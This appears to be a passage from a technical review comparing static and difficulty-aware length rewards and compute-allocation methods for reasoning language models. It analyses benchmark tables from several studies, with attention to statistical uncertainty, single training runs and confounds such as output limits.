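$$\phi_i(t) = \alpha\,(t-\tau_i)\,e^{-\beta(t-\tau_i)}$$

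where $\alpha$ sets how fast utility rises and $\beta$ how soon it fades. One price $\lambda$ applies to all problems. Each problem gets tokens until its marginal gain falls to $\lambda$, but only if its total utility exceeds its total cost, and otherwise it gets none. The method adjusts $\lambda$ until the allocations add up to the budget.

The second test matters because tokens before the threshold add to the cost without adding any utility. Take two problems with $\alpha$ = 0.02 and $\beta$ = 0.01, one with a threshold of 200 tokens and the other with a threshold of 2,000. At a price of 0.001 per token, the first gets 288 tokens, which cost 0.29 and give a utility of 0.73. The second would need 2,088 tokens for the same utility, at a cost of 2.09, so it gets no tokens, even though its marginal gain just past the threshold is twenty times the price.

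CLEAR predicts each threshold from the text of the problem. With an average of 256 tokens per problem, it solved 14.6% of the problems in a mixed set of competition and textbook problems, compared with 3.0% for equal budgets. It solved 33.0% compared with 9.0% in a set of mostly easy problems, and 6.2% compared with 1.0% in a set of mostly hard ones. At 2,048 tokens per problem, its lead was never more than 1.4 points.

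Most of the gain at small budgets comes from skipping problems that need many tokens, and the exact shape of the curve matters little. Wan and colleagues tested a simpler version that attempts the problems with the shortest predicted answers first and stops when the budget runs out. It solved 14.2% of the mixed set, almost as much as the full method.

The budget can also limit the number of answers instead of their length. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model answer each question 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times and takes the most common answer. For each question, the method picks the number that maximises accuracy minus a price per answer, and it adjusts that single price until the average number of answers fits the budget. The result is nearly optimal, with a small shortfall because the options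 come in steps and there may be no price that uses up the budget exactly.

When the true accuracies were known, the best allocation gave a single sample to each of the easiest questions and each of those the model could hardly ever solve, and gave the most samples to questions of medium difficulty. A classifier trained to imitate this allocation, using features of the question that take little compute to obtain, scored 57.5% on MATH with DeepSeek-V3 at an average of 2.73 samples, while random allocation scored 53.4% with 2.98. The classifier also beat random allocation by about four points with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B.

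The inverted U is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that partially solvable problems are the most sensitive, but part of it comes from voting. More votes help when the right answer is already the model's most common one, and can hurt when a particular wrong answer is more common. A longer chain of thought isn't limited in this way on hard problems, because it may reach a solution that none of the model's shorter attempts would have.

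## Static and difficulty-aware rewards compared in training

Studies of inference-time allocation leave the model unchanged, but a length reward changes it. The direct test is therefore to train separate models with static and difficulty-aware rewards and compare their accuracy at the same average length. Few experiments come close to this, because most also change the starting model, the training algorithm or the amount of tuning. Each additional change makes it harder to attribute the result to the reward.

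### Three rewards in one training set-up

Wu and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3 base models of three sizes on the same 40,000 problems, with the same group size, output limit and number of steps, and varied the reward. The static reward was Arora and Zanette's rule with a strength of 0.1. The two difficulty-aware rewards were ASRR, which penalizes length only on problems with a solve rate above 75%, and CODA, which does the same and adds a bonus for long correct answers on hard problems. Their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a weak penalty stays weak even when every answer is correct.

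The table shows averages over eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in general reasoning.

| Reward | 4B accuracy (tokens) | 8B accuracy (tokens) | 14B accuracy (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% (4,128) | 65.5% (3,546) | 70.2% (3,543) |
| Static | 62.0% (2,717) | 64.4% (2,773) | 69.1% (3,009) |
| ASRR | 61.7% (2,674) | 64.1% (2,575) | 68.1% (2,687) |
| CODA | 63.2% (3,276) | 65.6% (2,982) | 70.6% (3,018) |

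At 14B, CODA scores about 1.5 points higher than the static reward at almost the same average length. At the smaller sizes it leads by 1.2 points, but it uses 8% more tokens at 8B and 21% more at 4B, so those comparisons aren't at equal length.

ASRR does no better than the static reward. At 4B, the two are nearly equal in accuracy and length. At 14B, ASRR is a point less accurate but uses 11% fewer tokens. The 14B results by benchmark show where the differences arise. SVAMP consists of simple word problems, CSQA tests common sense, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

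| Benchmark | Static | ASRR | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 94.0% (264) | 94.0% (176) | 94.1% (187) |
| GSM8K | 93.7% (327) | 93.6% (265) | 94.0% (266) |
| MATH | 90.4% (1,821) | 89.1% (1,324) | 91.1% (1,605) |
| AMC 2023 | 78.1% (4,129) | 77.5% (2,998) | 82.2% (3,684) |
| AIME 2024 | 37.1% (7,780) | 35.0% (7,714) | 40.8% (8,394) |
| AIME 2025 | 27.9% (7,546) | 25.8% (7,659) | 30.4% (8,050) |
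| CSQA | 81.3% (220) | 81.2% (163) | 81.3% (206) |
| GPQA | 50.4% (1,981) | 48.8% (1,202) | 50.6% (1,756) |

CODA uses 7 to 8% more tokens than the static reward on the AIME sets and fewer on every other benchmark, which is the redistribution expected from a difficulty-aware reward. The AMC result fits less well, because CODA scores four points higher there with 11% fewer tokens. Extra tokens therefore can't explain the gain, although CODA may have divided its tokens better among the AMC problems.

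Nearly 90% of CODA's lead comes from AMC and AIME, which together contain only 100 problems. If every problem in GSM8K, AMC and AIME counts equally, the lead shrinks to about half a point, and CODA's average length is also lower, at about 700 tokens versus 740.

### How much 30 problems can show

At 14B, CODA leads by 3.7 points on AIME 2024. With eight answers to each of 30 problems, that is 98 correct answers out of 240 instead of 89, and some of the difference could easily be due to chance.

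He and colleagues evaluated 15 models three times each, sampling 32 answers per problem each time. On the AIME sets, a model's score typically varied between evaluations with a standard deviation of about one point. With eight answers per problem, the standard deviation would double to about two points, and the difference between two models would have a standard error of nearly three points. So CODA's lead on either AIME set alone is weak evidence that it is more accurate.

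The eight-benchmark average is more precise. The same calculation gives a standard error of roughly 0.6 points for the difference in averages. CODA's lead at 14B is more than twice that, so it is probably not due to random variation in the sampled answers.

It could still be due to chance variation between training runs. Wu and colleagues report one training run for each reward and size, and a second run with the same reward would give a somewhat different model. Jayabahu and Adeleke estimate this variation at about two points in their own experiments, though they trained a different model by a different method. Evaluating the same model more times doesn't reduce this variation.

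The choice of problems is a third source of uncertainty. If a model solves 37% of AIME problems, its score on a new set of 30 equally hard problems would have a standard error of almost nine points. Comparing two models on the same problems cancels much of this error, but not all, because the models may do well on different problems.

### Tuning and strength

Wu and colleagues used the recommended settings for the static reward and ASRR, but chose CODA's after "light validation". They also report 13 versions of CODA at 8B, with different strengths and thresholds, but only one version of the static reward. A static strength of 0.05 or 0.2 might have given a better trade-off, but one version isn't enough to tell.

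The extra CODA runs are useful all the same, because some of them match the static reward's length more closely than the default does.

| 8B model | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 64.4% | 2,773 | 25.4% | 7,327 |
| CODA, half the hard-problem bonus | 65.0% | 2,777 | 28.3% | 7,581 |
| CODA, stronger easy-problem penalty | 64.8% | 2,594 | 28.8% | 6,939 |
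| CODA, no hard-problem bonus | 64.9% | 2,530 | 27.5% | 6,548 |
| ASRR | 64.1% | 2,575 | 26.7% | 6,745 |

Three versions of CODA beat the static reward by 0.4 to 0.6 points with the same number of tokens or fewer. Each version was trained separately, so one lucky CODA run can't explain the pattern, though one unlucky static run could. The version with half the bonus is the closest match to the static reward. Its whole lead comes from AMC, AIME and CSQA, and it is slightly behind on the other four benchmarks.

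ASRR and CODA without its bonus both penalize length only when the solve rate is above 75%, and their average lengths are within 50 tokens of each other, but CODA scores 0.8 points higher. That gap is larger than the gap between the static reward and any of the three CODA runs. ASRR has a full penalty of 0.5 against CODA's 0.2, measures excess length from the shortest correct answer, and also penalizes wrong answers. Details like these seem to matter at least as much as whether the reward takes difficulty into account.

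Even the comparison between CODA and the static reward varies the strength of the penalty as well as whether it depends on difficulty. On a problem the model always solves, CODA's default penalty is twice the static one. The two are equal at a solve rate of 87.5%, and CODA's is weaker at lower solve rates. Training with a static reward twice as strong would have shown how much of CODA's saving on easy problems came from the stronger penalty alone.

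### A penalty on easy problems shortens hard answers

In the version of CODA without the bonus, penalizing easy problems also shortened answers to hard ones, an effect the theoretical argument leaves out. This version differs from the correctness-only run only in its penalty on problems with a solve rate above 75%. Its answers still shrank by 19% on AIME 2024, from 8,077 tokens to 6,548, and by 20% on AIME 2025, from 7,389 to 5,930.

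Some AIME problems are easy for the model, but probably too few to account for the whole reduction in length. With accuracy at about 30%, at most two fifths of the 2024 problems can have had a solve rate above 75%, and their answers would have had to shrink by nearly 4,000 tokens on average. It's much more likely that learning to write less on easy problems also made the model write less on hard ones.

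Adding the bonus at its default strength brought AIME answers back to 8,023 and 7,275 tokens, almost the same length as under the correctness-only reward. Accuracy rose from 27.5% to 29.6% on AIME 2024 and from 21.3% to 22.9% on AIME 2025. Without the penalty on easy problems, the same bonus made AIME answers only about 7% longer than the correctness-only reward did, so in this set-up the bonus mostly cancelled the penalty's side effect of shortening AIME answers.

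ASRR has no such bonus, and at 4B it shortened answers about as much as the static reward did. The static reward cut AIME 2024 answers from 9,618 tokens to 6,715, and ASRR cut them to 6,784. On AIME 2025 the two lengths were within 20 tokens of each other. ASRR's formula exempts problems that the model usually fails from the length penalty, but the model trained with it answered them just as briefly as one trained with a uniform penalty. This probably explains why ASRR gained nothing over the static reward.

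Wu and colleagues also measured the share of AIME answers that contained words such as "double-check" or "re-evaluate". It was 94.6% with the correctness-only reward, 93.8% with CODA, 89.8% with the static reward and 86.9% with ASRR. These words are a crude sign of checking, and longer answers are more likely to contain at least one of them. Still, the correctness-only and CODA models, which had the highest shares, were also the most accurate on these problems.

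### Separate budgets for each problem

In Jayabahu and Adeleke's AMC tests, the most accurate of six versions trained with a length budget tailored to each problem scored 83.0% with 5,996 tokens, 2.7 points above a version trained with a global length penalty (80.3% with 5,911 tokens). The six versions differed in their training problems and in how far the budget could fall. If chance alone moved each result by two points, the best of six would be expected to score about 2.5 points above their average. The version trained on the full dataset scored 79.2% with 6,264 tokens, which was less accurate than the global penalty and used barely fewer tokens than the original model. One of the six also seems to have been trained on AMC problems, which would give it an advantage on this test.

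Setting a separate token limit for each problem did not shorten answers much, even though it let GRPO learn from far more problems. Before training, Jayabahu and Adeleke scored eight stored answers to each of 3,000 problems under both kinds of limit. With one limit for all problems, all eight answers got the same score on about 52% of problems, so GRPO would have learned nothing from those problems. With a limit based on each problem's own correct answers, that share fell to about 1%.

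### DR. SAF and a length penalty

Chen and colleagues compare DR. SAF with a static length penalty on two models. The comparison on the larger model, R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B, is fairer because they trained both versions themselves. Their table doesn't mark the static result for the 7B model as their own reproduction.

| Benchmark | Original 8B model | Static penalty | DR. SAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.2% (2,135) | 93.3% (604) | 92.3% (521) |
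| MATH500 | 90.6% (7,051) | 92.4% (2,581) | 93.3% (2,168) |
| AMC | 83.5% (11,931) | 89.2% (6,166) | 95.6% (4,003) |
| OlympiadBench | 60.1% (12,895) | 68.4% (7,383) | 71.3% (5,766) |
| AIME 2024 | 67.9% (20,155) | 63.7% (12,303) | 66.0% (9,807) |
| AIME 2025 | 62.9% (20,992) | 54.7% (12,446) | 57.9% (10,692) |

DR. SAF averages 79.4% accuracy with 5,493 tokens, compared with 77.0% and 6,914 tokens for the static penalty. Since DR. SAF is ahead on both measures, the comparison needs no adjustment for length. It does better on every benchmark except GSM8K.

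It is hard to tell what produced the lead, because DR. SAF also has two features that the static baseline lacks. It rewards the model for correctly judging whether it has mastered a problem, and it prevents correct answers from getting negative advantages. Removing the second feature lowered accuracy by seven points on the 7B model, even with the difficulty-aware length reward still in place.

The choice of baseline may also have hurt the static reward. For each method, Chen and colleagues report the version with the highest accuracy per token. That measure favors very short answers, so a milder static penalty might have kept more accuracy.

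Different output limits complicate the comparison with the original model. Chen and colleagues tested the original models with a limit of 32,768 tokens but trained with a limit of 22,000. If they also tested the trained models with the lower limit, some of those models' losses on AIME came from answers that were cut off. The static model would have lost more accuracy this way than DR. SAF because its AIME answers were longer.

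An ablation on the 7B model comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward. Chen and colleagues replaced DR. SAF's length rule with a simple length penalty and kept the other two components. Average accuracy over five benchmarks fell from 75.3% to 67.5%. The paper's text calls this 7.74-point difference a reduction in length, but the table shows that it is the loss of accuracy. The static version also used 24% fewer tokens (2,105 against 2,773), so the drop overstates its disadvantage at equal length.

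Another model in the same paper, DR. SAF-Ext, helps to correct for this. It is a DR. SAF model trained for longer, and its responses are much shorter. It averages 68.4% with 1,601 tokens over the same five benchmarks, so it is slightly more accurate than the static version and uses far fewer tokens. Linear interpolation between the two DR. SAF models gives about 71.4% at the static version's length, almost four points above the static version's accuracy.

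That estimate is rough because DR. SAF-Ext had extra training, accuracy needn't change linearly with answer length, and the strength of the simple penalty may have been poorly chosen. But it suggests that roughly half of the 7.74-point drop came from the shorter answers and the rest from the rule.

The published 7B comparison supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. DR. SAF averages 69.1% accuracy with 3,438 tokens over six benchmarks, compared with 67.3% and 4,680 tokens for the static penalty. DR. SAF's accuracy lead comes almost entirely from AMC and AIME 2025, with a small contribution from GSM8K, and it is slightly behind on the other three benchmarks.

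### An output limit as a hidden static reward

He et al. compared CARE with two difficulty-aware methods, ALP and DAST, in the same set-up. ALP multiplies a per-token penalty by the solve rate, and DAST adjusts penalties using a token budget that depends on difficulty. CARE does not use the solve rate and penalizes length only when shorter answers in the group are more accurate. They tested the methods on AIME 2025, AIME 2026, MATH500 and the February 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

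The comparison does not include a static length penalty, but its correctness-only run comes close to one because it trains with a static cut-off. All the models trained with a limit of 6,144 tokens, and an answer that reached the limit before giving a result got no credit. The other methods add their own rules to this cut-off. Training for correctness alone reduced the 4B model's average answer length from 11,078 tokens to 7,767 on tests that allowed up to 16,384.

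The next table gives average accuracy in the main evaluation and in three further evaluations of the same models. Token counts are from the main evaluation.

| Model | Reward | Main accuracy | Mean of three | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Correctness only | 41.2% | 41.5% | 9,049 |
| 1.7B | ALP | 42.3% | 42.1% | 9,862 |
| 1.7B | DAST | 38.6% | 38.6% | 11,938 |
| 1.7B | CARE | 43.8% | 43.2% | 8,154 |
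| 4B | Correctness only | 54.8% | 56.3% | 7,767 |
| 4B | ALP | 54.9% | 55.4% | 7,389 |
| 4B | DAST | 44.1% | 44.8% | 11,811 |
| 4B | CARE | 57.4% | 56.9% | 6,907 |
| 8B | Correctness only | 58.6% | 59.2% | 8,371 |
| 8B | ALP | 58.8% | 58.4% | 8,292 |
| 8B | DAST | 57.0% | 57.3% | 9,350 |
| 8B | CARE | 59.6% | 59.8% | 7,707 |

Adding ALP to the cut-off had little effect. It made answers 9% longer at 1.7B, 5% shorter at 4B and 1% shorter at 8B. In the main evaluation it was slightly more accurate than the correctness-only run at all three sizes, but when the same models answered the same questions again in the repeated evaluations, it was almost a point worse at 4B and 8B. The accuracy differences at those two sizes therefore aren't evidence for either reward.

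CARE's lead is more stable, though smaller than the main results suggest. At 4B, it beat the correctness-only run by 2.6 points in the main evaluation and by an average of 0.7 in the other three, while using 11% fewer tokens. In the repeated evaluations, it beat ALP by 1.1 to 1.6 points at every size. This is evidence for adapting the reward to each problem, but little evidence for adapting it to difficulty, since CARE beat both methods that do so.

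DAST did badly, especially on the smaller models, where its answers were longer than the original model's. This may be due more to the implementation than to the idea. Chen and colleagues list results for R1-Distill-7B in which a DAST model used 2,162 tokens on MATH500, compared with 3,854 for the original. They also class DAST as an offline method, which learns from answers collected in advance, so fitting it into GRPO may have changed how it works.

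Each model was trained only once, an important weakness that these runs share with most of this literature. The three evaluations use new random seeds for sampling answers, but they all test the same trained model. The narrow confidence intervals that He and colleagues report therefore show how precisely they measured that model, not how a second training run would turn out.

### ALP against published models

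Xiang and colleagues tested ALP against models that other groups had released. They had too little compute to train every method in one set-up, so the models differ in training data, number of steps and sometimes starting point. They most directly measured how strongly each model varies its length with difficulty. They sorted problems by each model's own solve rate and divided the average length on the hardest 30% by the average on the easiest 30%.

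| Model | Type of length reward | Hard-to-easy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ALP | Difficulty-aware | 5.35 |
| Arora and Zanette, $\alpha$ = 0.2 | Static, correct answers only | 4.57 |
| Hou and colleagues, in stages | Static cut-off | 2.81 |
| DeepScaleR | None | 2.41 |
| L1-Max | Budget in the prompt, as a ceiling | 1.36 |
| L1-Exact | Budget in the prompt, exact | 1.01 |

ALP has the highest ratio, but Arora and Zanette's static rule achieves most of the same increase over a model with no length reward. Models can evidently learn to write much more on hard problems than on easy ones even when the reward doesn't depend on difficulty.

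The ratio is also hard to interpret because Xiang and colleagues cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens. DeepScaleR averaged 3,906 tokens on AIME under this limit, so most of its answers must have been at or close to the maximum, and its ratio without the cap could be considerably higher. Because the cap limits answers to hard problems, a model can raise its ratio mainly by shortening its answers to easy ones. An answer that hits the cap also usually counts as wrong, which moves its problem towards the hard end of the ranking, so a problem can rank as hard partly because its answers are long.

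A high ratio doesn't establish better accuracy either. With the 4,096-token limit, ALP used far fewer tokens than DeepScaleR, its starting model, with little change in accuracy. ALP scored 80% on MATH500 using 646 tokens and 24% on AIME using 2,254, while DeepScaleR scored 81% using 2,326 and 22% using 3,906. But the static models from Arora and Zanette and from Hou and colleagues started from R1-Distill-1.5B, which scored only 72% on MATH500 and 12% on AIME under the same limit. Any difference in accuracy between ALP and those models would mostly reflect ALP's stronger starting model.

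Xiang and colleagues also mixed MATH500 and AIME problems in different proportions and found that ALP used more tokens as the share of AIME problems rose. This finding adds little to the results on the separate benchmarks. The models answer each problem separately, so the result for any mixture is approximately a weighted average of the results on the two benchmarks.

Their runs on R1-Distill-1.5B also show how much the output limit matters. Reducing the limit during training from 8,192 to 4,096 tokens shortened AIME answers by 18%, from 3,331 tokens to 2,740. At the lower limit, multiplying ALP's penalty per token by ten shortened them by only 8%, from 2,993 to 2,740. On MATH500, the lower limit shortened answers by 21% and the larger penalty by 36%. The static limit therefore had more effect than the difficulty-aware penalty on the length of answers to hard problems, but less on easier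 ones. If two methods train under different limits, a difference between them on AIME may have little to do with their length rewards.

### Comparisons that change something else

Apriel-Reasoner, the 15B model from Pardinas and colleagues, generates 30 to 50% fewer tokens than Apriel-Base and scores higher on four benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. However, Apriel-Base had no reinforcement learning, so both the higher accuracy and the shorter answers could come from ordinary training under a 16,000-token limit, which the difficulty-aware penalty modifies only near the end. Pardinas and colleagues do not claim better accuracy than related difficulty-aware methods, and they say they ran no tests against them with matched compute.

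The DLER comparison has a similar problem, because the difficulty-aware version trained for 150 more steps than the static version. A fair control would train the static version for another 150 steps with its original reward. The DDCA ablation keeps the solve-rate factor in both versions and changes only how the algorithm compares lengths, so it tests normalization, not difficulty-awareness.

### Losses on easy and hard problems

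If the argument for difficulty-aware rewards is right, static rewards should reduce accuracy on hard problems. The experiments by Wu and colleagues can test this because they include runs with the same training but a reward only for correctness. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to those runs, in percentage points, with the two AIME sets averaged.

| Reward | Model | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
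|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 4B | +0.4 | −0.8 | −2.9 |
| Static | 8B | 0.0 | −0.3 | −2.8 |
| Static | 14B | −0.3 | +0.1 | −2.7 |
| ASRR | 4B | +1.1 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| ASRR | 8B | 0.0 | −1.1 | −3.1 |
| ASRR | 14B | −0.4 | −1.2 | −4.8 |
| CODA | 4B | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| CODA | 8B | 0.0 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| CODA | 14B | 0.0 | +0.8 | +0.4 |

The static reward lost accuracy mainly on the hardest problems. On AIME, accuracy fell in all six comparisons (three models, two AIME sets), by 2.8 points on average, though no single difference is reliable. The average has a standard error of about 1.2 points, counting only the variation from sampling answers. ASRR lost slightly more on the same problems, even though its formula is designed to protect accuracy on them. CODA kept its accuracy on AIME but reduced tokens there by at most 8%.

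Difficulty-aware rewards can lose accuracy on easy problems instead. At 8B, DR. SAF scored 1.9 points below the original model on GSM8K, while the static penalty scored 0.9 points below it. In the repeated evaluations by He and colleagues, the 4B model with ALP scored 90.7% on MATH500 and the correctness-only model scored 92.2%. This 1.5-point difference is small compared with the gaps on AIME, but it is much better established because repeated evaluations of either model differed by at most about 0.2 points. It also represents more problems, since 1.5 points on MATH500 is between seven and eight problems, while 2.8 points on a single AIME set is less than one.
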